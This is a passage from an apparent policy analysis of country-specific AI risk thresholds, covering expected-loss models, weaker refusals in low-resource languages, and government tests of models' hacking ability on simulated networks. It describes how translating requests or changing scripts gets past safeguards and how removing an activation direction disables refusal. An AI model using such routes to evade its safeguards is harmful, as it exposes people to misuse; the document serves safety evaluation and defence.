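The example assumes that attempts rise in proportion to capability. If they rose with the square of capability, the thresholds with all attacks at home would be about 3.2 in A and 1.4 in B, so the gap would shrink from a factor of 5 to about 2.2. If instead there were no attempts until a model reached capability 4, and then a hundred a year, the threshold would lie just below 4 in both countries, despite their different defences. The case for separate thresholds is therefore stronger when harm rises gradually with capability than when a single new ability makes an attack possible.

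The example also keeps v fixed as models improve, although a better model may find more ways in. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a contest in which a defender must hold every weak point and an attacker needs to breach only one. The defender does best by protecting all points equally, and the attacker by concentrating on one chosen at random. Adding a weak point has the same effect on the defender as increasing the attacker's budget. By the paper's formula, a defender with four times the attacker's resources has an 87.5% chance of holding out with one weak point, 50% with four and 25% with eight. So a model that exposes more flaws can raise the success rate as well as the number of attempts, unless defenders repair the flaws first.

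Defences may also affect how many people attempt an attack. In Varian's analysis of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if protection is cheap enough for the defender, relative to what is at stake for each side. If A's defences discouraged some attackers as well as stopping others, A's threshold when all attacks happen at home would be higher than 10.

Nobody knows v for a whole country. Murray and colleagues found little data on how often attacks succeed against different kinds of defender, partly because victims keep attacks secret and cannot report those they never noticed. Suppose v in B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is still 0.5 and the threshold still 2, but if the true rate is 0.9, B's expected loss is 180. Keeping the loss within 100 in that case would require a threshold of about 1.1. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems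 in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which companies often leave out. A margin based on uncertainty about v would be largest for countries whose defences nobody has measured, even if some turned out to be well defended.

Other terms are just as uncertain. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from nine human experts with those of a language model simulating experts. The humans expected AI to cause a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the increase the model estimated. An error that large would exceed the fivefold difference between A and B. But if n is wrong by the same factor in both countries, the ratio between their thresholds stays the same. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that B needs a lower threshold than A without knowing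 what either should be.

The example gives both countries the same tolerated loss, T, although countries differ in how much risk they accept. Thresholds rise in proportion to T. If B tolerated a loss of 500 and all attacks stayed within its borders, its threshold would be 10, the same as A's. A government might accept more risk because it expects large benefits from the model. But if attacks cross borders, some of the extra losses would fall on people in A, who have not agreed to them.

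Finally, judging risks by expected loss makes frequent small thefts and a tiny chance of disaster equally bad if their averages are the same. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators more often limit deaths by setting a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity, which can allow frequent minor accidents but rule out a rare disaster with the same average. Murray and colleagues think rare, extreme attacks probably account for a large part of expected damage, and that experts' estimates of the average may not capture them well.

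A disaster that spreads worldwide also narrows the gap between the two countries' thresholds. Suppose each attempt in either country has an extra one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a worldwide loss of 500,000. This adds 50 to the expected loss per attempt. If all other harm stays at home, the thresholds fall to 1.67 in A and 1 in B. If the loss from the catastrophe were ten times as large, they would be about 0.20 and 0.18. For such a threat, separate thresholds would make sense only if a country's defences changed the chance of the catastrophe.

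## Capability tests and safeguards in languages other than English

A model's ability and its safeguards both depend on the language the user writes in. A model may be less able in Yoruba than in English because it learned from much less Yoruba text, which would make it less dangerous in Yoruba. But it may also answer harmful requests in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, which would make it more dangerous. A developer that tests only in English will miss both differences.

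### How the two gaps combine

Suppose a model could usefully answer a share *a* of harmful requests in some language if it never refused, but it refuses a share *r* of all harmful requests in that language. If it refuses the requests it could usefully answer at the same rate as the rest, the share of requests that get useful help is *a* × (1 − *r*).

If a model never refused, it might give useful help with 90% of harmful requests in English and 60% in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training and testing models, however many people speak it. These two figures are invented, but researchers have measured refusals. Three small models refused an average of about 88% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text and 44% in low-resource ones. At those rates, users would get useful help with about 11% of harmful requests in English and 34% in the low-resource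 language. The low-resource language would be safer than English only if the 60% figure fell below about 20%.

A model may provide as much uplift, or more, in a language where it is less capable. Someone who reads only Yoruba can find fewer technical texts online than someone who reads English, so a mediocre answer in Yoruba may help that person more than a better answer in English helps an English reader. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) therefore recommends a separate baseline for each language, based on what people can find by searching in it. It also warns that English-only tests may understate a model's ability, since some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages.

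### What developers test in other languages

Developers report their tests in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports two tests of multilingual performance. GMMLU is a general-knowledge exam in many languages, and MILU is a similar exam in Indian languages. The card lists both under general capabilities, separately from the tests of biology, hacking and influence campaigns. They can show that a model is weaker in Telugu than in English, but not whether it could help a Telugu speaker make a weapon. Anthropic did not report the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages until February 2026, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

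Companies also test refusals in several languages, but mostly in widely spoken ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers tests with harmful requests in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and reports minimal differences between languages. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes tests with harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, graded by another model. Neither list includes a low-resource language, where refusals tend to be weakest.

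The Frontier Model Forum reports that tests and public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities are "especially concentrated in English". Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages and tend to focus on harms such as hate speech and toxicity. In February 2026 the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages and cultures.

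Capability tests in languages other than English are hard to build. A biology test in Swahili needs native speakers who are also experts in dangerous biology, and there are few of them. Export-control laws may limit who can see the questions, and each additional translator or translation service could leak sensitive material. The language of the request probably matters less for hacking, because testers can check whether an attack works in any case. A biology test often depends on long written explanations, so a weakness in the language could change the result more.

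Safety research has a similar bias. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025), a conference paper that reviewed nearly 300 publications, found a persistent and growing language gap in the field, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026). Lemofouet and colleagues selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records and found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. They considered only studies written in English, so they may have missed local work.

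### The joint tests by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has tried to develop a common testing method. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first pilot before its inaugural meeting in San Francisco. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. It showed that multilingual testing was possible, but that the institutes needed to agree on methods.

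The second exercise tested safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute and partners from eight other jurisdictions tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human graders then checked the answers in their own languages, and their verdict replaced the model's when the two differed.

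On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, with only about half of answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. Far more text is available in Japanese than in Swahili, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain these low rates.

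English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other model scored about 14 points lower. The choice of model could also matter more than the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 points in some categories. A developer therefore cannot assume that its model is safe in a language because another company's model did well in it.

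The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. A larger closed model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open-weight model passed between 14% and 35%. English had a small overall lead, which came from the closed model. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern by language across types of task and risk. An earlier benchmark, *MAPS* (2025), extended four agent tests to eleven languages and found a clearer pattern, with both performance and security worse outside English.

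The institutes treat their results as indicative because they ran most tests only once and mainly wanted to improve the methods. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. The exercises in different languages covered ordinary crime, privacy and fraud, not help with biological weapons, so they give little evidence about whether a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold in another language.

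### How translation and grading distort the scores

A translated request may no longer test what its author intended. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests about copyright became meaningless because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's works had expired in Canada, so a model that helped someone copy *The Waste Land* would have failed the test as written without breaking Canadian law. Machine translation into Cantonese also needed heavy editing because the software kept mixing in Mandarin.

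Testing agents in another language requires translating their software tools as well as the requests. The institutes translated roughly 1,000 tools, and some failed because a name had been changed in the task but not in the matching tool. These failures could affect the safety score, because Seah and colleagues counted an agent as failing some harmless tasks if it could not operate the tools. They counted it as failing some others if it refused to do them. A low pass rate could therefore mean that the agent was too cautious, that it had weak safeguards, which make it more dangerous, or that it lacked ability, which makes it less dangerous.

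Incoherent answers also make safeguards hard to assess. In the second exercise, when asked in Telugu whether a man was someone's parent, one model gave a muddled account of a film star and switched to English partway through. The answer revealed nothing private, but that is little evidence that the safeguards worked. If the developer later improves the model's Telugu, the model could give a dangerous answer instead.

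Translation errors do not explain the whole gap. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Mistranslation correlated only weakly with the safety gap, and its effect was probably concentrated in a few outliers. The paper attributes the gap to several connected causes. It also notes that jailbreaks first written in English may work less well in translation, which could make other languages look safer than they are.

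Automated graders can also hide a gap. Vij and colleagues found that the grading model and the humans disagreed about 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grading model often accepted these answers.

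Suppose that 15% of a model's answers are unacceptable in English and 25% in Telugu. If the grader misses a tenth of the bad answers in English but half of those in Telugu, it will report 13.5% for English and 12.5% for Telugu. The model will then look slightly safer in Telugu, although it is much less safe. In this example, the grader and humans disagree about 12.5% of Telugu answers, which is less than the disagreement Vij and colleagues found.

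Agents' work was even harder to grade. One grading model disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili for most types of task. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so testers cannot correct every language by the same amount.

Good automated grading is possible for some tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) describes a grader for ordinary agent tasks that its developers calibrated against human judgements in ten target languages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the cases the grading model had to decide, kappa ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Mandarin. Deciding whether an agent completed a task is probably easier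 than deciding whether an answer helps a criminal, but the result still supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to validate a grader separately in each language before relying on it.

### How much weaker refusals are in low-resource languages

In the best-known study, from 2023, Yong and others translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the model could be made to comply in 79% of cases with low-resource languages, compared with under 15% with high-resource ones. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so these figures are weak evidence about its current models.

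Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their 50 studies that safeguards remain much weaker in low-resource languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested versions of three open-weight model families, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as German and Japanese, 78.9% in middle-resource languages such as Hindi and Arabic, and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

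The models also refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they weren't simply failing to follow instructions. Model size doesn't fully explain the refusal rates either, because all three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, yet Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests in those languages and Qwen refused 28.8%.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that the decline is sudden rather than steady. It tested three small open-weight models in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by how much training text exists, and varied the wording and script of the requests. In the top two tiers, each model mostly refused in at least 75% of the combinations of language and variation. In the third tier, which includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, this fell to 50% for one model and 31% for the other two. Changing the script could also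 defeat safeguards in languages with plenty of text, so a good result in a language's usual script does not establish that a model is safe in that language.

These studies are from 2026, but they tested models from 2024 that are far smaller than the ones that cross dangerous-capability thresholds today. Anthropic found minimal differences between languages for Mythos Preview, which suggests that a leading developer can do much better, at least in languages with plenty of text. But in Aziz and colleagues' study, the middle-resource languages were only nine points behind the high-resource ones. Anthropic's seven languages all fall in those two groups, so even a model with a large gap in low-resource languages could have passed its test.

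### Why a model can represent harm but not refuse

One explanation for the gap is that a model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones in a language it knows poorly. Aziz and colleagues tested this by examining activations, the lists of numbers that a model produces at each layer as it processes a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests (H) and for harmless ones (N) and took the difference:

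v = (H − N) / |H − N|

This gives a direction v from "harmless" to "harmful". A request x with activations h(x) gets the harmfulness score s(x) = h(x) · v, which is higher the further its activations lie in that direction.

The researchers first worked out the direction from ten high-resource languages. When they removed it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests in those languages, so refusal depends on it. The researchers then used the same direction to score requests in other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Even in the worst cases, the chance was far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models therefore represented much of the harm in requests they went on to answer.

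The scores were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose that harmful requests in English score around 10, harmless ones score around 2, and the model refuses requests that score above 6. If harmful requests in Khmer score around 5 and harmless ones around 1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model doesn't refuse the harmful ones because they score below 6. When the researchers strengthened the harmful direction in the activations, the models refused many more of the requests in low-resource languages. These languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones, as expected if their scores start lower.

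Ifebi and colleagues also found scores that were too low to trigger refusal, especially in their third tier. In some of the lowest-resource languages, however, the models did not clearly represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In Guaraní the two were barely separate at any layer, and in Yoruba and Zulu a simple classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing them in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues could still separate requests in Yoruba, but they measured each model at a single layer, nearer the middle. The two studies also used different sets of requests, so their results do not establish how common each failure is.

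How to repair a safeguard that fails in one language depends on whether the model already represents the harm. If it does, the developer may be able to adjust the point at which the model refuses, using only a few examples in that language. If it does not, the developer probably has to train the model on more text in that language. An outside tester who can only count refusals cannot tell the two cases apart, so finding the right repair requires access to the model's internals.

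### What repairs achieve and what they cost

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to develop a fix. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label each request as harmful or harmless. If the request is labeled harmful, the method strengthens the harmful direction, which makes refusal more likely. Otherwise, it removes that direction. The researchers adjusted the classifier for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The table gives average refusal rates in six low-resource languages, calculated from their results.

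| Model | Harmful requests refused before repair | Harmful requests refused after repair | Harmless requests refused before repair | Harmless requests refused after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Average | 43.9% | 67.2% | 9.8% | 12.7% |

The repair closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages. It slowed the models by at most about 2% and did not lower average scores on a multilingual knowledge test. Refusals of harmless requests increased only slightly on average, but the increase was uneven. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests in Yoruba rose from 39.8% to 48.6%. Without the examples in each language, the method made Llama worse at separating harmful from harmless requests than it was before the repair.

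About a third of harmful requests still got through. For Gemma, the classifier had labelled nearly all of these harmless, so better calibration could help. For Qwen, the classifier had caught about two-thirds of them, but the model answered anyway. The researchers did not test the method against people deliberately trying to defeat it.

A company can instead place a separate filter in front of the model. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a jailbreak detector on 3,471 prompts in 11 languages to treat jailbreaks with the same intent alike in any language. Its F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 98.5%. It averaged 97.1% in languages absent from its training, which is encouraging for languages with few examples. The detector needs only the text of the request, so a company can use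 it with any model.

However, more than a third of the prompts in the detector's dataset were jailbreaks, and real traffic contains far fewer. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block about 100 innocent requests for every jailbreak. For a language with few speakers online, a company might not notice how often this happened.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe several other approaches. SEALGuard, a filter trained on requests from nine Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, a widely used filter designed mainly for English. Another group found that translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. That method is inexpensive, but translation errors can affect the toxicity check, and culturally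 specific harmful content often changes meaning in translation.

Some attempts to repair safeguards weaken them. When one group trained open-weight models to copy refusals from an OpenAI model, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some refusals in the training data were ambiguous. Filtering those out made the increase smaller. Another study found that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the training text is harmless. Training a model to improve its Hausa could therefore increase its ability and weaken its refusals, so developers should test both again afterwards.

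### Why a gap in one language matters everywhere

People can exploit weak safeguards in a language they don't speak. Ifebi and colleagues translated their whole benchmark with Google Translate, and anyone with an internet connection can use similar software. A criminal in London can exploit weak safeguards in Zulu as easily as one in Durban, and can choose whichever language has the highest value of a × (1 − r). A model's safeguards against deliberate misuse are therefore only about as strong as they are in that language.

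The problem grows with the number of such languages. If a model refuses a harmful request 44% of the time in each of three languages, and the refusals are independent, it has a 91% chance of answering in at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a request in one language is more likely to refuse it in another. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that jailbreak tests cover more languages than other tests, including languages that few customers use.

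This makes language a poor reason for setting a stricter threshold in one country. If a developer withheld a model from South Africa because its safeguards were weak in Zulu, people elsewhere could still exploit them. Fixing the safeguards would benefit every country. The developer should therefore judge whether safeguards are adequate across all the languages the model can handle, wherever it plans to deploy the model.

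The gap may be less dangerous than the failure rates suggest, because most of these studies count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, without checking whether a biologist or hacker could use it. A model that is weaker in the language may give a vague or wrong answer, and translating it back can introduce further errors. Automatic checks of language and text by Ifebi and colleagues found nearly all the answers coherent, but could not establish that they were correct.

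Commercial services have protections besides the model's own refusals. Anthropic adds filters for biology and hacking to Fable 5.1, and had found no critical-severity jailbreak for it by release. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from models, filters or both, so it recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If a model fails to refuse a dangerous request in Yoruba, a strong filter could still block the response, unless the filter is also weaker in Yoruba.

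Open-weight models limit what any of these repairs can achieve. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds that a handful of capable closed models have the strongest biology safeguards. It argues that these safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely download an equally useful model that answers the same requests. Repairing a language gap in a closed model therefore matters most when the model can do something dangerous that open-weight models cannot.

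Unintended harm to ordinary speakers does stay more local. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. This mistake endangers Hausa speakers who ask for advice and believe the answer, many of whom live in Nigeria and Niger. A benchmark translated from English might not mention these products.

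For local harms, it makes sense to adapt tests and safeguards to the places where people speak the language. A developer could consult local doctors before promoting a health assistant in Hausa, and delay the launch if the answers were unsafe. The developer would not need a different threshold for biological weapons, because poor advice about household products is a different kind of harm from help with a weapon. Even then, the relevant group is the language's speakers rather than one country's population, since Hausa speakers live in several countries and many of their neighbours speak other languages.

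Selling a model mainly in one language market does not confine the gap to that market either. Suppose a company sells a model only to Japanese customers and tests it thoroughly in Japanese. The model will probably have learned other languages from its training text, and a customer could misuse it in any of them. One of the models that Vij and colleagues tested officially supported only English but could answer in other languages. If the company could keep foreign users out, fewer people could exploit the gap, but people with access could still attack targets abroad.

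The company can reasonably spend more on Japanese, because mistakes there affect most of its customers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing effort in a similar way, with full capability tests in priority languages, basic tests in others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends choosing the languages based partly on the number of speakers, but also on where threats are active and where attackers are likely to exploit weak safeguards. A language with few customers could therefore still need thorough safeguard testing if the model is highly capable in it.

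## Cyber thresholds and unequal national defences

For hacking, how well the target's network is defended matters more than the language of the request. OpenAI's thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, so a model well below them could still break into the poorly protected systems of many ministries, hospitals and firms. Tests of a Chinese model in July 2026 are an unusually clear example.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

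Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by the end of the month. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), quickly tested its hacking ability.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software and records how far it gets in exploiting each one, up to running code of its choice. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 did not reach that stage with any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it with 20 on average. OpenAI's Astra later scored 100% on the test.

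The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

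The ExploitBench result alone could understate the danger from Kimi K3, because the test concerns one heavily protected piece of software that is the same in every country. The Last Ones contains weaknesses that a competent security team would probably have removed, so it is a better guide to what could happen where there is no such team. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. In a country with many such systems, a model with that ability is dangerous even if it can't break into a browser.

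The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route deliberately left for the attacker. It is therefore a poor guide to an attack on a London bank with security staff on duty all night. It is closer to an attack on an office with no security staff, although a real attacker would still have to get into the network, perhaps with a stolen password.

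Ten attempts are also a small sample. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure there is a probability d that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually gets in is:

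P = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table compares Kimi K3's success rate of 0.1 with the two strongest closed models' average of 0.65. The values of d are invented: 0.5 for a network with a good security team and 0.05 for one that hardly anyone watches.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of getting into the watched network | Chance of getting into the unwatched network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 69% |
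| 0.65 | 79% | 97% |

The weaker model is almost four times as likely to get into the unwatched network as the watched one. The stronger model is only about a quarter more likely to. A good security team would also make each attempt less likely to succeed, which would widen both gaps. The pattern suggests that national defences matter most for moderately capable models, which can defeat poor defences but not good ones. A threshold based only on hardened targets does not take effect until a model has passed through that range.

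Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, so the public versions would have helped an attacker less than the versions tested. Kimi K3, though weaker, may therefore have been more useful to some criminals.

### How quickly models caught up with hardened networks

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises figures on simulated attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of an attack on a company network as the best model of eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and performance fell sharply in some phases, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

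The NCSC also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, which is reassuring only where someone is monitoring the network. At £65 an attempt and a one-in-ten success rate, a criminal would spend about £650 on computing for each successful attack. Defenders who monitor their network might shut the criminal out long before the tenth attempt, but without monitoring the criminal could probably keep trying.

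The NCSC's finding that no public model could finish an attack soon went out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

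Without waiting for proof that the model had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning so that staff could interrupt risky actions. Less than four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new protections.

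In this case, reaching the highest threshold led to more safeguards and a short pause in some work, but did not keep the model from the public. Defenders everywhere had less than four weeks' public notice that a model of this strength was coming. A company with its own security team could do something useful in that time, but a ministry that installs software updates every three months might not have had an update due.

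Britain's AISI has since tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

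The models started outside the network's protected areas without any login details, and had to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research department's systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to do this, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

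Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network in some ways. A mistake in its router let the models reach protected services more directly than AISI intended, and the builders had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help from them.

The most important omission for comparing countries is that Zero Energy had no security staff or AI system to respond to an incident, only automated protection on its machines. The results therefore show that careful design alone may no longer keep out the strongest models, but they do not show whether good responders could have stopped the attack during those 15 hours. If they could, a country's advantage will depend less on how it configures its systems and more on whether it has enough people, or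 reliable enough AI, to monitor them.

Woodward and Rogoyski, who wrote before the Zero Energy results, judged that AI did not yet give attackers access where basic security was sound. Those results weaken that judgement for the strongest closed models. Downloadable models are also improving quickly. In November, Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it matches Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

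Real-world attacks have lagged behind these tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September a senior NCSC official warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, but that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Martin adds that the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

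Even in Britain, one of the better-defended countries, the attackers did not need to be able to defeat a hardened target. Countries where old weaknesses are more common are at greater risk from the same cheap tools. But the NCSC's evidence comes from organisations that noticed and reported an attack, so similar figures from a country with little monitoring might show no rise even if attacks had increased.

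### What national readiness scores measure

A developer that wanted to adjust its thresholds to national defences would need to measure those defences. The obvious starting point is the Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Its 2024 edition gives each of 194 countries a score out of 100, with 20 points each for laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation. Forty-six countries scored at least 95, while 105 scored between 20 and 85.

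The ITU bases its score mainly on a questionnaire that governments answer, with documents as evidence. Many questions are about whether something exists, such as a law against computer intrusion, a national strategy or a response team. A government can therefore earn points for a strategy that nobody carries out. The score does not measure how quickly a hospital installs patches or could restore its records from a backup.

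The index is also too coarse at the top to set thresholds. Britain, the United States, Rwanda and Tanzania are all in the highest group, so a developer that relied on the index would treat them alike, although Britain has far more security specialists than Tanzania. And if a low score led to stricter limits on a country's access to AI, its government would have a reason to make its answers look better. The index is more useful for finding gaps that a government wants help with, because the government then has less reason to hide them.

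The ITU's count of national response teams has a similar weakness, because a team may consist of a few people who cannot handle several large incidents at once. Costa Rica's national response team was ten years old when a group attacked the country in 2022 with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The attack began in April, when a criminal group called Conti broke into the finance ministry and then other public bodies. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and customs staff had to use paper forms. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million, which the government refused to pay. In May, the newly elected president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. At the end of May, a second ransomware attack forced the public health service to take its systems offline too.

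The criminals did this without today's AI models and without having to defeat a hardened browser. The damage came largely from how many services depended on a few systems and how long the government took to restore them. If Conti had attacked one ministry in a country with more responders and tested backups, the same break-in might have caused a week of disruption instead of a national emergency. Neither a capability test nor the number of laws a country has passed would have shown that difference.

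Costa Rica's experience also suggests that criminals don't always choose the weakest target. Ransomware groups want money, so a rich company with good security may attract them more than a poor ministry with none. But if AI makes each attempt much cheaper, criminals can profit from attacking victims who would pay less. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing that limit. Poorer countries may then lose some of the protection that being unprofitable gave them.

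Some evidence of this exposure comes from Africa. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) reports that attackers used Claude to gather information and build the infrastructure for a break-in at a North African government's technology authority. The attack exposed more than 300,000 national identity records and data on more than 500,000 companies. About 45 African governments now provide services through digital systems, so similar attacks could affect more of their citizens.

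The same article cites a warning from Interpol that 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa was AI-enabled. That figure is hard to interpret because it could include both a criminal who uses a chatbot to correct a phishing email and one who has an AI agent break into a network. It also leaves out unreported crime. South Africa's case is more informative about defences. About a decade ago, the state promised a national centre to coordinate cybersecurity, but it has not set one up, and banks and government departments are slow to share threat information systematically. So a country can lead its continent in AI development, as the Institute for Security Studies reports that South Africa does, and still lack an important part of its defences.

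### The same patch, installed at different times

The best argument against separate national thresholds for hacking is that countries use the same software. If a model finds a flaw in Windows or Chrome, it exposes users in every country, wherever the attacker got the model. The software's maker also writes one patch and offers it to everyone.

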